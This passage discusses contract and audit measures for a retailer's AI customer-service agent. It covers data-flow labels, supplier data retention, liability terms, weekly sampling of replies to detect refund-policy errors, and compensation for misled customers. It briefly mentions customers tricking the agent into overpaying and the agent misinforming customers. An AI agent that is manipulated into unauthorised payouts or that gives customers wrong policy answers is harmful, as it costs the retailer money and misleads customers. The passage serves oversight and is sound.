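Claim B should also rely mainly on a constraint, here information-flow labels with a fresh context for each customer's request. An auditor should confirm that every outgoing route passes through the label check, and compare a sample of labels with the records they describe.

As written, though, claim B is probably false from the first day. It allows customer data to be sent only to addresses that belong to the retailer or the customer, but a supplier that hosts the agent receives every email the agent reads. The claim needs an exception for the supplier. The retailer's labels can't control what happens to the data once the supplier has it, so the contract has to limit how long the supplier may keep it and how the supplier may use it, and an auditor has to check that the supplier complies.

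The chip made stolen card data less useful, although thieves could still steal it. As a similar precaution, the agent could write its replies using order numbers, and the mail system could add the customer's name and address afterwards. A leaked draft would then reveal much less.

Wrong labels, hijacked customer accounts and indirect leaks are still not covered. For these, the retailer should negotiate a liability cap close to the likely harm, prompt notice of any breach, and proof that the supplier's insurance covers AI. The contract should also specify how much of any payout goes to the customers whose data leaked.

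### Claim C: repeated tests, and a duty to compensate

For claim C, the retailer should measure how often the agent gets the refund policy wrong and compensate the people it misleads. Someone independent of the supplier could check 75 randomly chosen live replies each week, which would take about two and a half hours at two minutes each. Four weeks without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, as long as the agent hadn't changed in that time.

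The weekly sample can also serve as an alarm. Suppose the retailer investigates whenever it finds three or more errors in a week. If the true error rate is 1%, this will happen by chance in about 4% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, it will happen in 73% of weeks, so the retailer will probably notice within two weeks. A rise from 1% to 2% would trigger an investigation in only 19% of weeks and could easily go unnoticed for a month or more.

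The retailer should also promise to reimburse customers for any loss caused by a wrong answer, so that nobody has to go to a tribunal as Jake Moffatt did. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would misinform about 1,000 customers a year. If a quarter of them lost $60 each, reimbursing them would cost $15,000 a year, or 15 cents per request. The contract could require the agent's supplier to pay part of this, which would give the supplier a reason to reduce errors.

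A promise to honour whatever the agent says would tempt some people to trick it into offering too much. The retailer can exclude deliberate manipulation from the promise, though manipulation will sometimes be hard to prove. The $200 rule also still requires a person to approve any large payment.

But many customers will never find out that they were misled. If only one in ten asked for compensation, the bill would fall to $1,500, and the incentive to improve would shrink with it. Whenever the weekly check finds an error, the retailer should search its logs for similar replies and contact those customers itself. It will still miss customers who received wrong answers that were worded differently or were too rare to appear in the sample.
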